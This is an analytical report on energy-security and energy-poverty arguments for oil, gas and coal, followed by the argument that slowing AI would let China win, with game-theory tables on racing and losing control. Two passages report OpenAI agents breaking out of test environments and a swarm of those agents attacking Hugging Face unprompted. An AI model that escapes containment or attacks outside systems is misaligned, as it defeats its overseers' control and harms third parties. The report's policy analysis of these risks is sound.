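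Peabody did better in Australia, where parliament repealed the carbon tax in July 2014. In October the prime minister, Tony Abbott, said "coal is good for humanity", according to Eco-Business' *Research spanner thrown into coal's publicity machine*. But Abbott had won the 2013 election promising to end the tax, months before Peabody launched its campaign.

Peabody's publicity relied on an IEA scenario in which coal demand grew strongly because governments adopted no new policies. In November 2015 New York's attorney general found that Peabody had also quoted only this scenario to its shareholders, omitting others in which demand grew slowly or fell. Peabody neither admitted nor denied the findings but agreed to correct its disclosures. It had lost $749 million on its continuing operations in 2014, and in April 2016 it filed for bankruptcy protection. Mattera, in *Peabody Energy*, attributes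 the bankruptcy to a steadily shrinking market. The company had also borrowed heavily to buy an Australian miner in 2011, near the peak of coal prices. The bankruptcy does not prove that the public had rejected the energy-poverty argument, since power companies buy coal on price. Peabody emerged from bankruptcy in 2017 and continued mining.

### Chris Wright and the World Bank

Chris Wright later made the argument more persuasively. He founded and ran Liberty Energy, a Denver company that fractures rock for oil and gas producers, and published a long report called *Bettering Human Lives*. In its 2024 edition, he argued that ending energy poverty by 2050 was a better goal than net zero, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions to a level that nature or technology can fully absorb. Unlike Boyce, Wright accepted that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but he considered poverty more urgent.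 Liberty also set up a foundation to help African businesses sell bottled gas for cooking. In doing so, it answered the complaint that the industry only talked about the poor, and dealt with the smoke that actually causes the deaths.

Wright went on to conclude that poor countries need more coal and that rich ones should drop their climate policies, though neither conclusion follows. In March 2025, a month after becoming US energy secretary, he addressed the Powering Africa Summit, where the Energy and Policy Institute had asked about Peabody ten years earlier. He called Western warnings against coal nonsense and said it was paternalistic to tell Africans how to run their energy systems. The Trump administration was then closing Power Africa, the American programme that had helped finance new electricity connections in Africa. Wright later gave the IEA a year to abandon its net-zero agenda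 or lose the United States as a member, according to Patteson (2026), in *World Bank scraps climate financing after facing pressure from Trump*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pressed the case at the World Bank, whose largest shareholder is the United States. In April 2025 he called on the bank to put more money into fossil fuels (Schonhardt 2025, *Bessent accuses World Bank and IMF of climate 'mission creep'*). The bank lifted its ban on financing nuclear power that June. Bessent welcomed this in October but, The Dallas Express reported, also wanted "financing for gas, oil, and coal" and an end to the bank's goal of devoting 45 percent of its financing to projects with climate benefits. The bank had been exceeding that goal. E&E News' *US pushes World Bank climate target to the brink* puts the latest annual figure at $39.2 billion, or 48 percent of the bank's financing.

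In late June 2026 the bank's board dropped the goal but kept the rest of its climate plan and agreed to review it, according to the World Resources Institute's *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan* (2026). Dropping the goal does not require the bank to finance fossil fuels, and it had never stopped supporting gas plants and pipelines. But in July it approved $875 million for Côte d'Ivoire and offered the government technical help with a national gas plan (World Oil's *World Bank supports Côte d'Ivoire gas strategy with $875 million financing* (2026)). In October the bank's president, Ajay Banga, defended gas and described wind and solar as a "top-up" at its annual meetings in Bangkok, according to The Big Shift Global's *Climate and energy crises bite in Bangkok* (2026), written by campaigners against fossil fuel finance.

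These decisions favour gas and nuclear power, so they are closer to what Osinbajo wanted than to what Peabody wanted. They also came after a change of government in Washington, and it is hard to tell how much the bank's other shareholders were persuaded and how much they gave way. They had not given way on everything by mid-October 2026, when Bessent was still asking the bank to lift its ban on financing gas extraction.

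## Energy security as a case for oil, gas and coal since 2017

Besides appealing to the needs of the world's poor, Peabody was among the companies that told American regulators in November 2017 that coal plants at risk of closing made the power grid more secure. Energy security means reliable supply at bearable prices, including during a war or embargo. Companies that invoke it contrast the damage global warming does over decades with the more immediate danger of an embargo or blackout, which can leave people cold that same winter.

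### Ninety days of fuel

Rick Perry, President Trump's first energy secretary, took this case to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets. On 29 September 2017 he proposed that grid operators in some regions pay certain power plants their full costs plus a profit, whatever the market price of power. To qualify, a plant had to keep 90 days of fuel on site. Coal and nuclear plants could, but most gas plants could not, because their fuel arrives by pipeline as they burn it. Perry said the grid's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from disruption, was "threatened by the premature retirements of these fuel-secure traditional baseload resources", according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Declines DOE-Proposed Resiliency Compensation, Will Review Issue* (2018). His main example was the polar vortex of 2014, when extreme cold strained the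 eastern grid.

Federal law required evidence that the existing market rules were unjust or unreasonable, and then that the new payments would be fair. On 8 January 2018 all five commissioners, four of them Trump's appointees, found evidence of neither. They wrote in FERC's *Grid Reliability and Resilience Pricing* (2018) that the grid operators had identified no past or planned closure that might threaten resilience. They also objected that the plan would pay every eligible plant "regardless of need or cost to the system".

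Richard Glick, a Democratic commissioner, called the plan a "multi-billion dollar bailout". He pointed out that nearly all serious disruptions start in the power lines, not at the plants, and that fuel piles can freeze or flood. In a cold spell the week before the decision, coal plants accounted for nearly half of the forced outages on the largest eastern grid, according to early reports. Neil Chatterjee, a Republican, voted with the others but would have preferred temporary payments to plants that might close before FERC finished studying the question. His worry was reasonable, since a freeze in Texas in February 2021 shut down gas wells and power plants, and more than 200 people died. Fuel on site would have helped some of those plants, though coal units and a nuclear reactor also failed.

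Gas producers had opposed Perry's plan alongside wind and solar companies, since subsidised coal plants would have taken business from them. Because the plan was rejected, electricity customers did not have to pay for it. In 2018 the administration considered using emergency powers to keep the plants open instead, but shelved the idea.

### Gas for Europe

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The next day, LNG Allies (2022), a trade group for American exporters of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas chilled until it can travel by ship, wrote to President Biden with three other organisations. They asked Biden to:

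- express public support for American oil and gas production
- set up a joint council with the European Union on gas infrastructure
- have the Energy Department approve six pending export applications immediately
- press FERC to decide all its pending export and pipeline cases within six months
- release $300 million for gas and other energy projects in central and eastern Europe

They wanted "virtual transatlantic gas pipelines" in place by the following winter and compared the task to the Berlin Airlift.

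Europe did need new gas supplies, because Russia had supplied more than 40 percent of the EU's imported gas and cut most of its pipeline deliveries in 2022. In late March, Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, created a joint task force and set a goal of 15 billion cubic metres of additional LNG for Europe that year and about 50 billion a year of additional American LNG by 2030. The Center for LNG (2022), another industry group, replied that its members could build but that regulators "must do their part". By the end of April the Energy Department had approved four of the six applications. Germany opened its first floating import terminal in December, ten months after the invasion.

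American exporters easily beat the target for 2022, increasing their deliveries to the EU by more than 30 billion cubic metres. But nearly all of this gas came from existing terminals. A new export terminal takes about four years to build, so one approved in 2022 could not supply Europe that winter. European buyers also outbid poorer ones for some of the gas. Pakistan, for instance, could not afford the prices and had blackouts.

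By the time new terminals could open, Europe needed less gas. The EU's gas consumption fell by about a fifth between 2021 and 2023, or roughly 80 billion cubic metres a year, which is more than the additional American supply planned for 2030. Part of this drop came from mild weather and factories that cut production because gas cost too much. The rest came from saving energy and switching to other sources. Critics of the export boom argued in a September 2024 letter, released by Senator Markey's office (2024), that Europe's energy system had recovered since 2022.

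### The export pause

On 26 January 2024 the Biden administration stopped approving new licences to export LNG to most countries while it studied the effects on climate, the economy and national security. Bloomberg's *Biden Urged to Reverse LNG Pause by Global Business Groups* reports that business groups from the United States, Europe and Japan jointly protested.

The industry was already complaining about permit delays before the pause began. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *API urges Biden administration to reject calls to halt permits* (2024) quotes a letter in which trade groups led by the American Petroleum Institute complained that a permit that took seven weeks under Trump now took 11 months on average. A coalition letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave a similar current figure of more than 330 days, but called this only "more than twice as long" as under the previous two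 administrations. The trade groups led by the petroleum institute also warned in their letter that a pause "would only bolster Russian influence", according to Pennsylvania Business Report's *Industry groups call for end to permit halts for LNG exports*.

That warning was greatly exaggerated for the near term, because the pause did not stop any working terminal from shipping gas or any approved one from going ahead. The United States was already the world's largest LNG exporter, and terminals under construction were due to nearly double its capacity. Some opponents also overstated Europe's dependence on American gas. In a letter published by the Senate Energy Committee, senators wrote that European allies had imported "nearly half of all of their natural gas needs" from the United States in 2023. The United States supplied that share of Europe's LNG, but only about a fifth of all the gas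 the EU imported.

A federal judge in Louisiana blocked the pause on gas export approvals in July 2024. In December the Energy Department published a study finding that unrestricted exports could raise American wholesale gas prices by about 30 percent by 2050. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the department to resume approvals. The pause had delayed some projects by about a year, and American households and factories may pay more for gas because of its reversal.

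### Keeping the Campbell plant open

Trump also declared a national energy emergency that day. In April 2025 he signed executive orders to revive the coal industry and keep power plants on the grid, partly because AI data centers were increasing demand for electricity. On 23 May, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay available. The department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it require a plant to run during a war or an emergency. It then renewed the order every 90 days and issued similar ones elsewhere. By April 2026 the orders had delayed the retirement of at least 4.4 gigawatts of coal capacity, according to POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026).

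Inside Climate News' *Unpacking Trump's Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal* points out that the owners of these coal plants had not asked for help, unlike the gas exporters of 2022. Consumers Energy, which owns the Campbell plant, had spent years arranging to replace it. The government was now making the security argument for coal over the objections of the states.

The Department of Energy defended the orders by saying that Campbell had run regularly when demand was high and wind and solar output was low (*Energy Secretary Keeps Coal-Fired Generation Operational in the Midwest*, 2026). This is evidence that the plant was useful at those times, but not that anyone would have lost power without it, because other plants might have run instead. Earlier, three of the five plants then under such orders had produced no electricity since the orders took effect (News From The States), and some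 needed extensive repairs.

A federal appeals court rejected the first Campbell order on 11 September 2026. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), three D.C. Circuit judges held that an emergency exists only when there is a risk of substantial harm from a power shortage and immediate federal action is needed because the states cannot or will not deal with it. Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had already examined the closure and found that the replacements would be cleaner, cheaper and more than sufficient.

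The ruling did not close the plant. In November the department issued a seventh order, this time citing winter storms (Dwyer, 2026, *New federal order keeping Michigan coal plant open cites winter storms*). The order runs until 12 February 2027. A group of states led by West Virginia asked the full court to reconsider "at a hard moment for the grid" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, 2026) reported in early December that the court had refused the department's request to overturn the ruling.

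Consumers Energy says it has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). Earthjustice, whose lawyers fought the order, uses the company's filings to put the cost at $642,000 a day up to June (*Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants*, 2026). It is unclear who will pay. Kiefer estimates that customers in Wisconsin alone faced $117 million in costs before the ruling (2026, *Court ruling spares Wisconsin ratepayers costs of keeping Michigan coal plant open*), but critics had warned that customers would have to pay even if a court overturned the orders.

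Coal companies gained little from this spending. Feaster (2026) calculates in *Cost of coal plant emergency orders already more than $300 million* that plants under the orders burned less than 1 percent of the coal used for American electricity in the period, and that Campbell burned nearly all of that small share. In January 2026 alone, American coal consumption fell by more than 6 million tons from a year earlier.

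### Hormuz and the case for renewables

The main reply to the security argument is that wind, solar and efficiency offer more security than imported fuel. The biggest test of this reply began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and a fifth of its LNG trade. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Lessons on Energy Security after the Hormuz Crisis* (2026) reports that oil rose from around $70 a barrel to between $90 and $120 in March, while Asian LNG prices more than doubled. Missiles destroyed or damaged about 17 percent of Qatar's LNG export capacity, and repairs may take three to five years.

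*Is Hindsight 20/20?* (Bousso, 2026) reports that oil and gas were moving through the Strait of Hormuz again by late June, after more than 100 days. But *Why LNG is Falling Harder Than Oil in Hormuz* (Sassi, 2026) reports that LNG traffic had fallen 92 percent since late 2025 and that no LNG tanker passed through in late August.

The Energy Transitions Commission, a coalition of companies and environmental groups that supports net-zero emissions, argues that clean energy is "structurally immune" to such shocks. Between 70 and 90 percent of its cost is paid upfront, so a blockade can delay new solar panels, but installed panels keep working. A gas importer has to keep buying fuel, whatever the market price.

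"Immune" is too strong a word, because China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, and about half of all seaborne sulphur, which battery supply chains need, also passes through Hormuz. Defenders of fossil fuels add that the wind drops and the sun sets, while a coal pile or a gas store can last for weeks. Most grid batteries run for only a few hours, so a windless week in January is still a serious problem for a country that depends on renewables. But this justifies only keeping some fuel plants in reserve, which a country can do while burning less fuel in ordinary weeks. The coalition itself accepts burning more coal briefly in a crisis, provided nobody builds new coal plants. Fuel reserves also run out, and Bousso thinks the world's oil stocks were approaching dangerously low levels when the strait reopened.

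Producing fuel at home provides less security than its sellers suggest. LNG Allies told Biden in 2022 that the global market sets energy prices. For oil, this means American drivers pay more when the Strait of Hormuz closes, even though the United States is a large oil exporter. American LNG avoids the strait, so its sellers can offer Asian buyers a safer route, but they can protect those buyers from price rises only through fixed-price contracts.

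Governments and customers have responded to the shock by turning to both renewables and fossil fuels. Chinese solar exports doubled in March 2026, and fifty countries set records for solar imports. Asian power companies also burned more coal to replace missing gas, and even the better-protected Asian markets were making new decisions about nuclear power, coal and long-term gas contracts, according to an analyst quoted in New Energy World. IEA head Fatih Birol said countries were turning to whatever energy they had at home, from renewables to coal (Gas Outlook, 2026). The agency's November outlook described a permanent change in how the world uses energy, but four of its five scenarios showed only small reductions in fossil fuel demand, according to *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026). The shock made energy security more urgent, but oil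 and gas companies can no longer assume that pursuing it favours their products.

### Why the argument worked better in 2022 than in 2018

When FERC rejected Perry's plan in January 2018, he was asking regulators to act on a failure that had not happened. In 2022 the danger was already visible in the war in Ukraine and in European gas prices, which climbed to more than ten times their usual level. Perry also had no foreign enemy to blame. Coal plants were closing largely because American gas was cheaper, and an American energy secretary could hardly treat American gas as an enemy. In 2022 Vladimir Putin was deliberately withholding fuel, so a company selling a substitute could present itself as part of Europe's defence.

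The gas companies could also name a harm from delay, whereas nobody could say what would go wrong if FERC took another year to study resilience. Winter was months away, and each week an application spent in Washington looked like a week lost. This was misleading for terminals that would take years to build, but it was easy to understand.

The difference may be due as much to who was deciding. FERC had to apply a legal test to evidence, while Biden and his officials had wide discretion and wanted to help an ally. The Campbell case supports this explanation. The department could declare an emergency on its own authority, but when judges examined the claim almost sixteen months later, they rejected it. By then the plant had run for more than a year past its closing date.

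### Borrowing the AI race

Fossil fuel companies have since argued that their fuels are urgently needed to compete with China in AI. In January 2025 Chevron announced a plan with the investment firm Engine No. 1 and the turbine maker GE Vernova to build up to four gigawatts of gas power for American data centers. Chris James, the founder of Engine No. 1, presented the project as a way to secure American leadership in AI. In 2021 Engine No. 1 had won three seats on ExxonMobil's board after arguing that the company was unprepared for a world that burns less oil. ExxonMobil also plans a gas plant to serve data centers, with equipment to capture most of the carbon dioxide.

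Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the same argument in July 2025 to defend keeping old plants open. His department had just warned in a study that blackouts could become a hundred times more frequent by 2030. The department assumed that 104 gigawatts of existing plants would close and counted only new projects very likely to be finished, so it came close to assuming the shortage it predicted.

Data centers do need more electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. They run day and night, so gas and coal plants suit them better than solar farms without storage. But, as with Peabody's case for coal, the need for electricity does not establish a need for a particular fuel. Gas plants may even take longer to build. By 2025 buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of several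 years, while a developer with a grid connection could often finish a solar farm with batteries in less than two years.

The AI race is also a weak basis for emergency orders. Utilities and state regulators can anticipate most data centers years ahead, and the D.C. Circuit held that this kind of long-term planning belongs to the states. The argument works better with politicians who already believe that the United States must build AI as fast as possible. It gives coal and gas companies a stake in that belief, because they would lose their reason for treating the extra power as a matter of national security if the United States could slow down without losing to China.

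## The claim that slowing AI would let China win

AI developers and their investors have mostly argued that the United States would lose to China if it slowed down. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

An AI developer that says slowing down would let China win can concede nearly everything its critics say about the danger, because the more powerful AI is, the more it seems to matter who builds it first. Cigarette makers could not have used the evidence on lung cancer as a reason to sell cigarettes faster.

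### From facial recognition to copyright

In 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the journalist Liu wrote a paper on how technology companies have used the argument. Liu retold much of it in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer. Hashim edits Transformer, an AI policy publication whose main funder, according to a disclosure in the article, is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Liu writes that the foundation also funded think tanks that shaped American chip policy towards China and once gave OpenAI $30 million.

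Liu dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people at nearly all mental work). He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. According to *The New Yorker*, one official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

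In 2018, senators summoned Mark Zuckerberg after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Their main concern was privacy, which had little to do with China. Zuckerberg argued against regulation by warning that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the argument official standing in 2021. It recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

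In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in "Situational Awareness" that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on data centers and power supplies. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests in chips, data centers and energy companies, so he profits if people act on his argument, though his investments also suggest that he believes it.

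OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan. It cited China in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data.

These companies all cited the threat from China but asked for different things, which is a good reason to check whether each request would help against China. Looser copyright rules might, since more training data can improve a model, but it is harder to see how Facebook's handling of its users' data would.

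### Is China in the same race?

The China argument combines four claims that its users rarely separate:

1. China is racing for the same goal.
2. The American lead is narrow.
3. Rules would cost the United States that lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the added risk of going fast.

China's published policy gives the first claim little support. The AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Brookings describes it as a programme for using AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reports no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, a step that a state project to build AGI would need.

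Hawks, who put beating China first, have good replies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government would be unlikely to announce a secret weapons programme in an economic plan, and Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI. Beijing could also change its mind quickly once it sees what American models can do, as Aschenbrenner predicted it would.

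The hawks' argument also does not depend on the first claim, because a Chinese company could overtake an American one without a national plan for AGI. A fast follower that only wants to sell good software might still end up with the most powerful model. But if there is no secret project, American talk of a race could help start one.

### A narrow lead in models and a wide one in chips

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reports the criticism that talk of a contest exaggerates what Chinese AI can do. That criticism became harder to make in July 2026, when the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model ranked above most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,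 says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

The American lead in computing power is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates it at about nine to one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has cited an analysis putting the total computing capacity of Huawei's chips at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, told Congress that Chinese startups in particular lack chips and capital.

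Anthropic says Chinese models stay close to American ones with much less compute because of smuggled chips, American chips rented in foreign data centers, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Developers commonly distill their own models, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese labs, including Moonshot, of distilling Claude without permission. In July 2026 it urged tighter export controls, arguing that its Chinese rivals were closing the gap this way (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

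If Anthropic is right about copying, its evidence weakens the case for moving fast. An American company that moves faster gives its imitators something better to copy, so the lead depends at least as much on guarding models as on building them quickly. Hawks answer that a lead of even a few months could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development, because a small lead might then grow too fast for copying to close it. This is possible, and it is the best reason to care about such a short lead.

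Chinese AI companies are already winning some customers in the United States. Moonshot released K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and adapt. The US government considered restricting such models. Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, a startup group, said that a ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models, including Chinese ones (ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026)).

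ChinaTechNews reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and other executives defended open systems in a joint letter that month, saying such systems help make advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable and widely available". Those advantages have little to do with American safety rules, and dropping the rules would not make Claude free to download. Costly new rules could still push more customers towards Chinese models, especially if they applied only to American developers. Amodei has proposed mandatory pre-release safety tests for all models, open and closed.

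### What rules would cost

Since August 2023 China has required companies to pass a security review and register with its internet regulator before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public, and since September 2025 it has required them to label AI-generated content. Chinese labs caught up a good deal with American labs while following these rules. Hawks object, correctly, that the reviews are largely about political content and that the 2023 rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. So China's experience is evidence that a country can require checks before release and stay competitive, but it provides little evidence about the effect of limits on training.

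Some rules would slow American AI companies more than others. Letting outside inspectors work inside a company should cause little delay. A waiting period, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one, would cause more. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. The delay to office work automation would use up more than half of a six-month lead over China but less than half of a twelve-month one. Labs that rely on copying American models would presumably slow down too.

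Going fast also causes delays. According to Parrack, OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by them. Parrack thinks a steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might not slow the United States down at all. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly one company's setbacks in one year.

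Parrack also argues that the United States could spend part of its compute advantage on safety. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Speed rises less than compute because researchers cannot run everything in parallel. A lab with that advantage could match its rival's pace with a fraction of its own chips. Parrack himself raises the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies kept competing with one another.

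### Would a Chinese lead be worse?

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online quoted this with disapproval in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). His fear is reasonable, because the Chinese government already uses facial recognition and censorship to control its population, and better AI would make both cheaper. Better AI might also give China a military advantage that nobody could reverse.

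Even if the danger of China winning is real, it may not be larger than the alternative. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. Bauschard adds that if AI did become powerful enough to override everything else, nobody should assume that the United States would still control it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also accepts that the competition is real but questions whether there is a finish line that gives the first country to cross it a permanent advantage.

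Hawks can reply that an American halt would not remove this last risk, because a Chinese lab could build the same system with less care. That is a strong argument against the United States stopping on its own, but a weak one against safety tests, unless the tests take so long that they amount to a halt.

### When racing is the best choice

The case for racing depends heavily on whether the winner stays in control, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or to go slowly. Leading is worth 100 to a country, and living with the other's lead is worth 20. If only one races, it leads. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of leading, which is worth 60 on average. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

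| Winner always stays in control | China goes slowly | China races |
|---|---:|---:|
| **United States goes slowly** | 60, 60 | 20, 100 |
| **United States races** | 100, 20 | 60, 60 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, since it gets 100 rather than 60 if China goes slowly, and 60 rather than 20 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race. In this version the race does no harm, because both countries end up with the same 60 they would have had if both had gone slowly.

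Now suppose that faster work makes it more likely that nobody controls the result, an outcome worth 0 to both sides. The chance of this is 10 percent if both go slowly, 50 percent if one races and 70 percent if both race. Each new payoff is the old one multiplied by the chance that somebody stays in control. If both go slowly, for example, each side gets 90 percent of 60, or 54.

| Speed raises the risk of losing control | China goes slowly | China races |
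|---|---:|---:|
| **United States goes slowly** | 54, 54 | 10, 50 |
| **United States races** | 50, 10 | 18, 18 |

The United States now does better by going slowly if China does, though it still does better by racing if China races. If both race, each gets only a third of what it would have had if both had held back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could rely on the other to do the same. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing even if it is sure that the other will hold back.

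Hawks can accept the second table and still want to race. With these numbers, going slowly is better only if the United States thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and a data center is harder to inspect than a missile silo. Hawks may also think a Chinese lead would be worse than the table assumes. If a Chinese lead were worth 0, as bad as losing control, going slowly together would be worth 45 and racing alone 50, so racing would be best again. If a Chinese lead were still worth 20 but losing control were worth −100, racing alone would be better than going slowly together only if its risk of losing control stayed below 28 percent. People who agree about the risk can therefore disagree about racing if they value the outcomes differently.

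Formal work on such races goes back at least to "Racing to the Precipice" by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013). In their model, several teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. Disaster can become more likely when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other, or when they know more about each other's abilities. If everyone knows the race is close, the leader has to be less cautious to stay ahead. Hawks cite a narrow lead as a reason to hurry, but in this model a narrow lead also makes hurrying most dangerous.

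In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One of them, Anthony Aguirre, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

The tables leave out war. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous, since a rival that cares about its survival would believe the same thing and might attack before being overtaken. They add that a race could undermine the liberal democracy it is supposed to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which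 manufactures most of the world's advanced chips.

The example also leaves out partial slowdowns. A country that is already ahead can slow down somewhat and stay ahead, and in 2026 the argument was increasingly about how much it could slow down.

### Selling chips to China to beat China

People who agree that America must beat China have drawn opposite conclusions about chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted few rules at home and wide exports. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he said it showed that President Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies". Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". He argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips,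 called export controls "misguided".

Anthropic wants both chip controls and safety rules. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened the controls, stopped distillation and gained a commanding lead. In the other, Chinese labs have caught up with American ones, partly by using American compute.

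Each policy serves the commercial interests of the company that backs it. Nvidia earns money from exports, while Anthropic competes with Chinese models that customers can download for free, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The two sides also disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. If it is close, denying China chips for a few years could decide the outcome. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and if he is right, market share matters more. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* attacks Anthropic's paper for assuming that transformative AI will arrive within two years and that nothing done later will count.

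Huawei's tiny share of computing capacity suggests that China cannot soon replace Nvidia's chips, so export controls do limit it. But Kimi K3 suggests that the controls have not kept Chinese models away from the frontier. The Sacks position has a further problem as an argument against safety rules, because a government that sells China more chips and then rejects rules on the grounds that China is so close has helped China to get close.

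### Amodei's six-week delay

Amodei, the head of a leading AI developer, had long supported a version of the race. In 2024 he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would build AI quickly while denying chips to their rivals. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace and used the critics' own word about his industry. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", "while building it too fast is reckless".

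He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan was to put outside evaluators inside each company, then have companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He also urged the American government to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, as Stan reports.

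Hawks and the Chinese government both objected to Amodei's essay. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump, who opposed slowing down. China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while also wanting to hold it back. Amodei does want both, and the two aims can be compatible, because chip controls would give the United States something to trade for an agreement. But China has little reason to sign an agreement that only preserves the American lead.

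On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down a little on its own. It had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the files that contain the trained model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Better security is a safety measure, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, because a rival that stole the weights would catch up immediately.

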